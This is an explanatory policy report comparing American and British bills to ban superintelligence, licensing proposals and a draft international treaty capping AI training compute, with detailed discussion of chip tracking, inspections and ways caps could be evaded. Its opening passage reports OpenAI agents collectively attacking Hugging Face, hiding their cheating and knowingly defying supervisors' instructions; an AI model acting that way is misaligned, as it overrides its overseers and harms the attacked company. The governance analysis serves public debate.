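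The test about disempowering humanity avoids these problems, but nobody can safely run it. The nearest thing to evidence is the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July. Axios reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents took part, tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. This is alarming, but hacking one company falls far short of disempowering humanity. The original reference to "undermining" the US government could have applied much more broadly, because a system that was very good at political propaganda might do that.

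### Warning signs

The American bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples are a system's ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted the bill's ban on systems with these characteristics. Stan, however, describes self-modification only as a warning sign, and in the sponsors' original summary, the new agency would monitor dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal.

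Banning systems with these capabilities would be very different from putting them on a watch list. Any chatbot can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one, so a ban on systems that can deceive people would cover nearly every general-purpose model since ChatGPT. Even if the law counted only deception that nobody had requested, it would cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the version of Astra that OpenAI scrapped in October. A ban on systems that can modify their own functions would cover any coding agent with access to its own software.

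The rule on weapons could extend the ban beyond general-purpose AI, because a DNA model like Evo 2 might help someone design a pathogen. Regulators could sensibly monitor these characteristics, but automatically banning systems that have them would outlaw most of the industry's current products.

### The pause, the new department and the penalties

The pause on "advanced" AI would be much easier to apply because, Stan reports, it covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. A thousand H100s at 40% of full speed would need almost ten months to do that many. The EU presumes systemic risk at the same threshold, which is a hundredth of Aguirre's cap.

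Of the eight models in the earlier comparison of training compute, only GPT-4 exceeds the threshold. Evo 2, the largest specialised model, used less than a quarter of the threshold amount, so work on proteins, DNA and weather could continue without an exemption. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of "medical breakthroughs". That is fair for drug research, but better diagnosis has come mostly from larger and better general models, which the pause would hold back. The pause wouldn't stop progress in general models entirely, since DeepSeek-R1 was trained with less than half the threshold amount.

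The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Congress could extend the pause for years by refusing to fund the department, and a president who disliked the pause could shorten it by quickly appointing people who would write weak rules.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Reviewing plans in advance would give the department some control over systems a company never sells, which EU law may miss. The department would still need a way to find out about plans a company didn't submit.

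Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. A company can't treat dissolution as a business expense, the way it might treat an EU fine of 3% of turnover. But a government might hesitate to dissolve a company whose models run in thousands of hospitals and offices, so prison is probably the more credible threat.

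The bill is still much narrower than the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders had introduced six months earlier, in March. That bill would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. It would slow both narrow and general-purpose AI, since both need chips.

### The British bill's security test

The campaign group ControlAI drafted the British bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, as it explains in *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition doesn't compare AI with human abilities.

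Under this definition, a system that outperformed every lawyer and novelist in Britain would be legal if it posed no such threat, while a narrow hacking system that could disable the security services might be illegal. The definition describes the danger better than a count of domains does, but a regulator would find it no easier to test in advance whether a system meets it. The draft therefore also restricts "precursors", which include computing power, certain skills and automated AI research.

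The Home Secretary would have to list at least four precursor skills: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. A skill counts only if the system can use it "independently", without meaningful human direction. Evo 2 should therefore stay legal, because a biologist has to direct the work. This requirement handles specialised scientific tools better than an American rule against any system that provides uplift.

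The rules on skills come close to banning progress in general-purpose models. If a developer's work makes a model materially better at one of these skills, the draft presumes a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the developer ignored a risk that a reasonable person would not have taken. A breach of the Home Secretary's mandatory precautions would normally be enough to prove this, if it was connected with the risk.

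Those precautions must include filtering the training data and managing other abilities that could transfer to the listed skills. Programming is one example, because understanding how software works makes it easier to find flaws in it. A company might be able to improve a model's coding without improving its hacking, but it would be taking a serious legal risk by trying.

The draft also makes automated AI research a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. It is the first law or bill considered here to prohibit a kind of research directly. The draft defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers didn't fully specify. Read literally, the offence could cover software that automatically designs and tests a better weather model or spam filter, which few supporters of a ban on superintelligence want to punish with prison.

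Frontier labs might find the rule on automated research fairly easy to satisfy. Research counts as automated only if no person specified or approved the AI's objectives, designs and methods before each material stage. An engineer could therefore approve an AI's plans without properly examining them, and the research would not count as automated. The draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when it defines the precursor skills, but not when it defines automated research. Parliament could fix this by requiring meaningful review. It could also exclude narrow AI research by limiting the offence to research on general-purpose models.

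Unlike the EU's AI Act, the British draft has no general research exemption. A defendant couldn't escape conviction for intentionally developing superintelligence by showing that the work was meant to produce benefits or was a by-product of other research. This would stop companies from relabelling prohibited work as science. The ban also binds the Crown, so the British government couldn't build a superintelligence for itself, a possibility that worried Dean Ball about the 2025 statement.

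### Enforcing the British ban

Enforcement would begin with the companies that supply computing power. The Home Secretary could require large providers to record who uses their AI chips, how much and, as far as the provider knows, for what purpose. Any provider that suspected an offence would have to report it. Inspectors could enter business premises, examine records and test the AI systems there. They could also stop the company from watching the tests, so that developers couldn't train a model to pass them. If a precursor skill became dangerous, the Home Secretary could order a company to stop for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no rule.

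A company convicted of developing superintelligence could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with $30 billion in annual sales, the maximum would be $3 billion, compared with $900 million under the EU's AI Act. If the company carried on, a court could add about $4 million a day. The court would also have to order the model's weights, training data and hardware destroyed, unless investigators needed them as evidence.

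These powers are largely limited to Britain. The ban applies if a substantial part of the technical, computational or organisational work takes place there, so Google DeepMind couldn't avoid it by having its London staff train a model on American chips, but could by moving the whole project abroad. The draft would therefore require the government to seek a worldwide ban and to hold a ministerial meeting on the subject at least twice a year.

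Britain is unlikely to pass the bill. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to argue for a new law. Such private members' bills rarely pass, because they lack parliamentary time and government support (Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 11 September asking him to back the bill, but the government said it did not support it (The Next Web's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026)).

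*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government is exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Sobel counts over 125 parliamentarians in a coalition that wants binding rules on the most powerful AI, though not all of them necessarily support a ban. He hopes that Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to start international talks.

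### Licensing bills before Congress

By December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three serious alternatives to the Sanders–Casar ban. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

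| Proposal | Main sponsor | What a developer of a new frontier model would face |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | A pause, then a charter and approval; a permanent ban if the model is superintelligent |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government tests before internal or public use, safety standards and possible limits on the growth of capabilities |
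| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent evaluation and government approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act could limit the pace of AI development without defining superintelligence. It would let CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or the resources it uses to develop them, and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. An official could set a limit for one company in response to test results, which is easier than writing a definition in 2026 that will still work in 2030. But a different official could remove the limit just as easily.

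The act would also cover in-house use and hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The government could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks that models can complete, mostly in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace that would increase it 32-fold in 18 months.

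Republican support has been hard to keep even for much weaker rules, such as those in the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version, which two Republicans led in July and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, cosponsored. That version would have required audits and incident reports and replaced differing state rules with a single national standard. Trahan's revision would let stronger state laws stand, and Jay Obernolte, the original sponsor, has not formally signed on to it. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy.

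Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Congress had not passed even milder measures by September. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

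### The lawsuit and the White House Accord

Some campaigners have also gone to court. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

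The suit faces serious obstacles. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property, and a risk of future catastrophe is not such a loss. A judge who agreed with the nonprofits would still have to decide which models counted as "the most advanced", with less technical help than a regulator would have. Any order would bind only the companies in the case, so their competitors could keep building such models. The suit could still force the companies to explain under oath why they are building something they have called dangerous.

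President Trump has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. As Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

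The accord may matter more than the bills in the short run, even though it doesn't prohibit any system, because the companies have agreed to it. Outside auditors could build the expertise that a licensing regime would need. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to approving models, so Congress might be able to pass some version of it without asking the president to reverse course.

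Many safety groups think voluntary measures are inadequate. Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations told the Senate that earlier commitments reached "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory standards and independent audits as a minimum, but did not ask for a ban. The signatories include Public Citizen, which sued two months later to stop frontier development, and the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the call for a prohibition. They may think licensing is the most they can get from this Congress.

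### Public opinion and the odds in Congress

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, think AI is developing too fast, while 8% think it is developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Hashim and colleagues describe a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown.

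These results make it easier to argue for regulation, but respondents weren't asked whether they would give up better general-purpose AI while keeping narrow systems. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might be satisfied with audits. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll came closer because it was about superintelligence specifically, but its questions didn't mention any downsides of restricting it. Future polls may be harder to interpret if the president leads people to think "superintelligence" means all AI.

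The Sanders–Casar bill also has some support inside the industry. Fortune quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should take the gamble. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks the most likely outcome on the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Both speak only for themselves, but their support makes it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of people who don't understand the technology.

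The main opponent is Trump, who told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described AI as a race the United States was winning. Casar says that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. This concern is reasonable if a rival could catch up within months. The bill instructs the government to pursue such an agreement but does not make the pause conditional on one.

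Some people who fear superintelligence also stop short of supporting the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its sponsors but called for a "more measured approach". Representative Brad Sherman takes the risk of extinction seriously and consulted Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a bill of his own. But his office says a future pause is unlikely, and he has proposed research into the threat instead.

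The bill's framing may also limit its appeal. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, presents the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs", which is more likely to win over progressives than Republicans. The divide isn't absolute, since Sanders and Steve Bannon have both campaigned against data centres.

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the prospects for AI legislation. But bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends that month, so sponsors will have to reintroduce all of these proposals. Trump can veto them until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. So a ban on superintelligence looks very unlikely before then, unless a disaster changes the president's mind, but a licensing law with some Republican support is at least plausible.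 The ban's supporters seem to understand this. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that they want it to be a priority for Democrats running for president in 2028, and quotes Sanders as saying that candidates have "got to start talking about it now".

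## A draft treaty that caps training compute

A law passed in Washington or London can't stop a developer in another country, so the American and British bills both direct their governments to seek an international agreement. Scher and colleagues published a draft of one in November 2025. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using the AI they already have. Its fifteen articles limit the computation used to train a model, the number of chips anyone can keep outside a monitored facility, and research into better methods. The United States and China would run the treaty together, and other countries would join later.

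### The limits on training

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

The main prohibition starts at a thousandth of Aguirre's cap and a tenth of the threshold for the Sanders–Casar pause. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They therefore chose a compute level at which they expect models to be safe with current methods, and left a margin for better methods.

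Anyone planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to give a new international technical body the training code, an estimate of the compute required and supervised access to the data. Inspectors from both countries at the data centre would then have to approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying.

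The developer could use only methods on a whitelist kept by the technical body. The list would cover model design, training algorithms and ways of selecting or generating data. It would not cover prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Without a whitelist, a developer could stay under the cap and still get a much stronger model with a better method. An unfamiliar method in the code would also suggest that someone had been doing banned research.

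These rules allow a good deal of general-purpose AI. A company could train a chatbot like Llama 3 8B with approval, while a DNA model as large as Evo 2 would need an exemption. The limits therefore separate weak AI from strong AI, and the treaty relies mostly on the exemptions to distinguish narrow systems from general ones.

### Models that already exist

The cap comes too late for many models. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. *Summary* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) own short account of the treaty, puts the number above 10^25 FLOP at about 30. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, so no government could recall every copy.

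The treaty would let people keep running existing models but would cap further training at 10^23 FLOP. For GPT-4, that is half of one percent of the compute used in its original training. The EU would let a company use nearly seventy times as much before treating the result as a new model.

Developers might still get around this limit. It applies to each training run, and the definitions leave unclear whether successive runs on one model count together, so a developer could avoid inspection by training the same model many times, using less than 10^22 FLOP each time. A developer could also train a new small model on the answers of a powerful old one. Inspectors could use the whitelist to stop this in runs that need approval, but not in smaller ones. The treaty could borrow Aguirre's accounting rules, which would close both gaps by adding the old model's computation to the new one's total.

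### Exemptions for self-driving cars and medicine

The technical body could exempt activities that its Director-General considers safe. The draft names self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations as examples. An exemption could allow a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP, or create a presumption that a smaller run will get approval. The United States and China would appoint the Director-General jointly, and each could veto any exemption.

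Many narrow systems wouldn't need an exemption. The developers of AlphaFold 2, for example, wouldn't even have needed to ask for approval. The hard cases are products like Microsoft's planned healthcare model, which would probably exceed the cap and could do much besides medicine. The draft gives the Director-General no test for how narrow an exempt system must be. Its closest guidance is in the research rules, which protect work that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities".

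That is vague, but the inspectors would have better evidence than most regulators. The EU's rough test relies on total computation and the kind of output a model produces. Inspectors under the treaty would see the code and data before training began, so they could challenge a company that called its model a radiology tool but planned to train it on most of the internet.

The vetoes are more worrying because Chinese officials could refuse an exemption to an American drug company to hold back a competitor, and American officials could do the same to a Chinese carmaker. Fear of retaliation might keep both sides reasonable, but a diplomatic dispute could still end companies' long-term investments in narrow AI.

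### Why sixteen chips

Owners of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to move it to a facility open to inspectors or open its current site to them. The rule would also cover any cluster whose AI chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips in different buildings would count as one cluster if they worked together or had a fast enough connection. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers do now.

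Sixteen H100s are about what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Each can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about twice as many less precise 8-bit ones. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at half of full speed, which brings the rate back to roughly 989 trillion. The whole cluster would then perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second, and would reach the two main limits after:

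10^22 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10^24 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

A small laboratory could therefore train a model for a week without asking permission, but it would have to train continuously for two years to reach the prohibited level.

Combining several clusters makes the wait much shorter. In distributed training, each cluster works on its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges updates with the others, so the clusters can be in different buildings. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) finds that this usually adds little to the computation needed, except when there are many clusters with limited memory and slow connections. If we ignore the extra computation, 24 clusters of sixteen chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in a month. Forty clusters would match the training compute of GPT-4 in a year,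 using 640 chips that cost about $20 million in 2025. The treaty would forbid linking clusters this way, but a shop that sells sixteen chips can't know what the buyer will connect them to.

### How better methods weaken the cap

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so controlling chips addresses only part of the problem. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^24 / 3^t after t years.

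| Years from now | Training needed (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |

If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take only 10^22 in about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3). At that level, developers no longer need approval. By then, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be as capable as one that takes 10^26 today, five times the computation used to train GPT-4.

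Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could undermine the treaty with little warning.

The Director-General could respond by lowering the cap, but an emergency change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it. Lowering the cap would also require monitoring ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible. They therefore also want to restrict research into better methods.

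Parshall assumes, following earlier work, that methods would improve by 50% a year under a treaty like this. At that rate, the computation needed would fall a hundredfold in about 11 years. For the cap to last 30 years by the same measure, such a ban would have to slow progress to about 17% a year. It is harder to say whether anyone could detect secret research well enough to achieve that.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study led from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) doubt that any fixed limit can hold indefinitely, partly because chips are also getting faster and more numerous. They think verification should mainly give governments time to prepare defences against what new models can do. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would be enough, since some attacks, possibly including biological ones, are far cheaper than defending against them.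 If Baker and colleagues are right about the cap, the treaty might gain a decade or two. That would still be very valuable if researchers used the time to learn how to control superintelligence.

### Finding the chips

To enforce the sixteen-chip rule, governments would first have to locate the chips. Owners would have to report their clusters, and officials would check the reports against sales records, electricity use, satellite images and interviews with people who build data centres. They would start with the largest sites. The table combines the treaty's planned timetable with Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard clusters of each size are to find.

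| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Can officials find it? | Planned deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Yes | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Perhaps not | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Hard | Year 2 |

A cluster of 1,000 chips is the biggest worry, because officials might miss it and it could finish a prohibited training run in under two weeks. The timetable is also looser than the treaty's, which gives governments 120 days to locate and move every cluster above the limit.

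*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and concludes that, as the permitted amount of computation falls, finding hidden chips is the first part of such agreements to fail. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that there are only about 500 sites that large in the world. Inspectors could therefore visit all of them.

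For smaller sites, sales records are more useful than satellites. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Smaller firms presumably use most of the other 4.5 million for ordinary work, but the forty clusters that could match GPT-4 would need only 640 of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and those chips won't appear in any register that relies on honest reporting.

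So few factories can make advanced AI chips that officials could track each new chip from production to a monitored site, and they would stop production wherever they couldn't. Chips usually stay in use for only a few years, so a hidden stock that nobody could replace would gradually wear out or become obsolete. The treaty's success would then depend on whether hidden chips lost their value faster than better AI methods made them dangerous.

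Electricity meters could reveal even the smallest clusters. Parshall calculates that sixteen H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as twenty American homes, whereas most businesses close at night. Sacramento's electricity company has flagged smaller loads, giving police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts. British Columbia's utility cut cannabis growers' electricity theft by over 80%, at sites that each used about as much electricity as a sixteen-chip cluster.

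A cluster inside a factory or a large office is much harder to spot, because the building's own use hides it. Officials would have to inspect sites in person. In many of Parshall's scenarios, this would take about 30,000 inspections a year in the United States, roughly as many as the country's workplace safety agency carries out now. That is expensive but possible for a government that wants to catch private violators.

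If the United States or China cheated, its government could block an inspection of its own territory, which is a serious weakness in an agreement between rivals. The treaty would allow challenge inspections of suspected sites within 24 hours, but at most twenty a year in each country, and only if the whole governing council agreed. The two countries would be the council's first members, so each would have a veto. A refusal would look suspicious, and each country's spies would still be watching the other. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft uses as its model here, has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

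A higher cap would be far easier to enforce. Parshall calculates that a secret run of 10^27 FLOP, Aguirre's limit, would occupy about 20,000 H100s for two years and draw 32 megawatts. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough electricity to hide that. Scher and colleagues still favor a lower cap because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think a cap set too high could be fatal.

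### Checking what the chips are doing

A monitored data centre could run existing models for customers but could not train large new ones. The simplest way to enforce this is to limit the connections between chips. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when answering questions, so slow cables make training impractical but still let the chips answer questions. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun parts of the declared work to check that the results match. If they still couldn't be sure that the operator was complying, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

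Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could each work largely on its own. Three rely on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews, and spying. Governments could start using these fairly quickly, though nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal team. The three technical layers, and the secure computers they need for analysis, were mostly unfinished in 2025.

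| Tool | What it would do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Produce a signed record of what each chip ran | Chips that a hostile owner can't hack |
| Network taps | Record a sample of the data passing between chips | Redesigned hardware, for the strongest version |
| Power and other sensors | Show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Suitable sensors and better methods of analysis |
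| Trusted clusters | Rerun declared work without leaking secrets | A site that both countries accept as secure |

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They consider verification workable, but one of their schemes needs purpose-built devices in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked.

Chips already in use can't reliably provide the signed records. Baker and colleagues found several cases in which lone researchers with small budgets had broken leading companies' security features. Replacing four million H100s with safer chips would cost about $120 billion. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip controls able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they would rely on inspectors stationed on site, like the two resident inspectors at each American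 nuclear power plant.

The low cap also requires unusually precise monitoring. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to catch thousands of chips running for months at a time, and expect the external devices to leave a margin of error. Suppose inspectors could account for 99% of the computing in a data centre with 100,000 H100s. The remaining 1% would equal 1,000 chips, which could finish a prohibited run in twelve days. Power readings alone therefore can't enforce this treaty, which would also need the slow cables and employees willing to report what they saw.

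### Powerful models in permitted use

All of these checks work better on training than on inference. Scher and colleagues concede that inspectors can much more easily tell whether someone is training a model than whether an existing model is doing dangerous work, such as helping to design its successor. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, Scher (2025) also acknowledged that it is hard to tell benign AI from dangerous AI.

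In August 2025 Scher and colleagues didn't think this mattered much yet, because existing models weren't clearly able to advance AI research by themselves. That judgement looks out of date. By late 2026 a general-purpose model had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams reported, and METR had found that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving fast. A treaty signed now would leave these models running in monitored data centres.

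People could also make existing models more capable without further training, by letting them reason for longer or by writing better software around them, as Microsoft did for diagnosis. The technical body would keep testing old models to measure how much new prompting methods improved them, and it could limit how fast chips run. Neither measure would let inspectors see what a model was being used for. AI companies already scan their customers' requests for signs of bioweapons work, so a similar check for AI research is conceivable, but Scher and colleagues don't know how reliable it would be.

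They answer that governments should act before models become dangerous to run. This is a good argument for acting quickly, but it also means the draft suits the models of 2025 better than those of 2026. A government adopting it today would probably have to add rules about what the most capable existing models may do, or switch some of them off.

### Enforcement and political will

A country that broke the treaty would face sanctions first and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on its data centres. A country leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. Scher and colleagues admit these exit terms may be hard to enforce, as North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Threats would be even less credible against the United States or China, since both have large nuclear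 arsenals. The treaty would last between those two only as long as each preferred it to an AI race.

In the draft's commentary, Scher and colleagues acknowledge the treaty's drawbacks. The world would go without some beneficial AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments would also gain powers to track chips and researchers that an authoritarian leader could misuse. Scher and colleagues argue that the current path is worse, because between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but less so to anyone who thinks it is many decades away.

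They also admit that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to the treaty. MIRI answers that many policies looked impossible until shortly before governments adopted them, and that a near miss, public pressure or a better understanding of the danger could change minds quickly. That is true of some policies, but governments never adopted plenty of others, so it is a better reason to have a draft ready than to expect anyone to sign it.

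MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole treaty at once. The United States and China might begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, tracking the chips within their borders and funding research on verification. They could then warn each other before large training runs, and agree on binding limits only after testing inspections together. Many of the technical tools are still years away, so if a crisis suddenly made governments willing to act, inspectors would have to start with cameras, low-bandwidth cables and switching chips off.

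## Checking that banned research is not being done

Research is much harder to police than computing hardware. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but a few people with a small cluster can invent a better training method and describe it in an email. The draft treaty's compute caps would gradually lose their effect if such research continued, so Scher and colleagues would ban some of it outright. That ban would probably be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce.

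### What the draft treaty would prohibit

Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train AI outside monitored facilities or to get around the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- better designs for AI chips

A research division of the treaty's technical body would sort this work into prohibited research and controlled research, which could continue under monitoring. Countries would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing anything prohibited. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

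Under Article IX, each country would need an agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punishes violations and gives people a secure way to report accidental discoveries. A footnote suggests governments might consider treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

The commentary is stricter than Article VIII, which covers methods that would "significantly" increase a model's abilities or "dramatically" reduce the computing it needs. The commentary would cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. The difference matters for a project like Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's weights during training that came from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that Muon cut the training time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, or by 21%.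 The article might allow this because the reduction isn't dramatic. But five such savings, if their effects multiplied, would cut training time by more than two-thirds, which is about a year's progress at the rate the treaty assumes. The research division would have to restrict small improvements too, or they would gradually defeat the ban.

The treaty encourages research on diagnosis, but a better medical-imaging model becomes a difficult case if its design turns out to be useful elsewhere. In 2015 researchers in Germany published U-Net, a network for outlining cells and other structures in biomedical images. Several years later, developers built the image generator Stable Diffusion around a version of it. A reviewer in 2015 would have had no good reason to stop U-Net, and by the time its wider use was clear, the design was already widely available.

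Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a neural network do, is the most awkward case. Suppose a team studying how a model reasons finds that a fifth of the model's layers do almost nothing, so developers could train a smaller model that works just as well. Article VIII applies to research based on its effects rather than its purpose and has no general exemption for safety research, so the team would probably have to report the finding and keep it secret. In a similar real case, Anthropic researchers described in 2022 how language models continue patterns from earlier in a text, and a Stanford group then used a test of that skill to design a faster alternative to the transformer.

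Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, and interpretability research may help them learn how. The research division could classify this research as controlled and let approved teams share results privately. That would slow the research down, but stopping it could make the halt permanent.

### How little computing a new method needs

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much hardware this kind of research takes. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, listed 36 innovations that developers had used to pretrain Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they were based on. For each innovation, Barnett added up the computation used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the speed of the researchers' chips.

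A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. So would a limit of roughly 10^21 FLOP, about what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Both limits are well below the treaty's monitoring thresholds, which would let anyone keep sixteen H100s without inspection and use 10^22 FLOP in a training run without asking permission. On the treaty's assumptions, sixteen H100s would perform 10^21 FLOP in about 18 hours.

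| Innovation | What it does | Computation (FLOP) | Hardware (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
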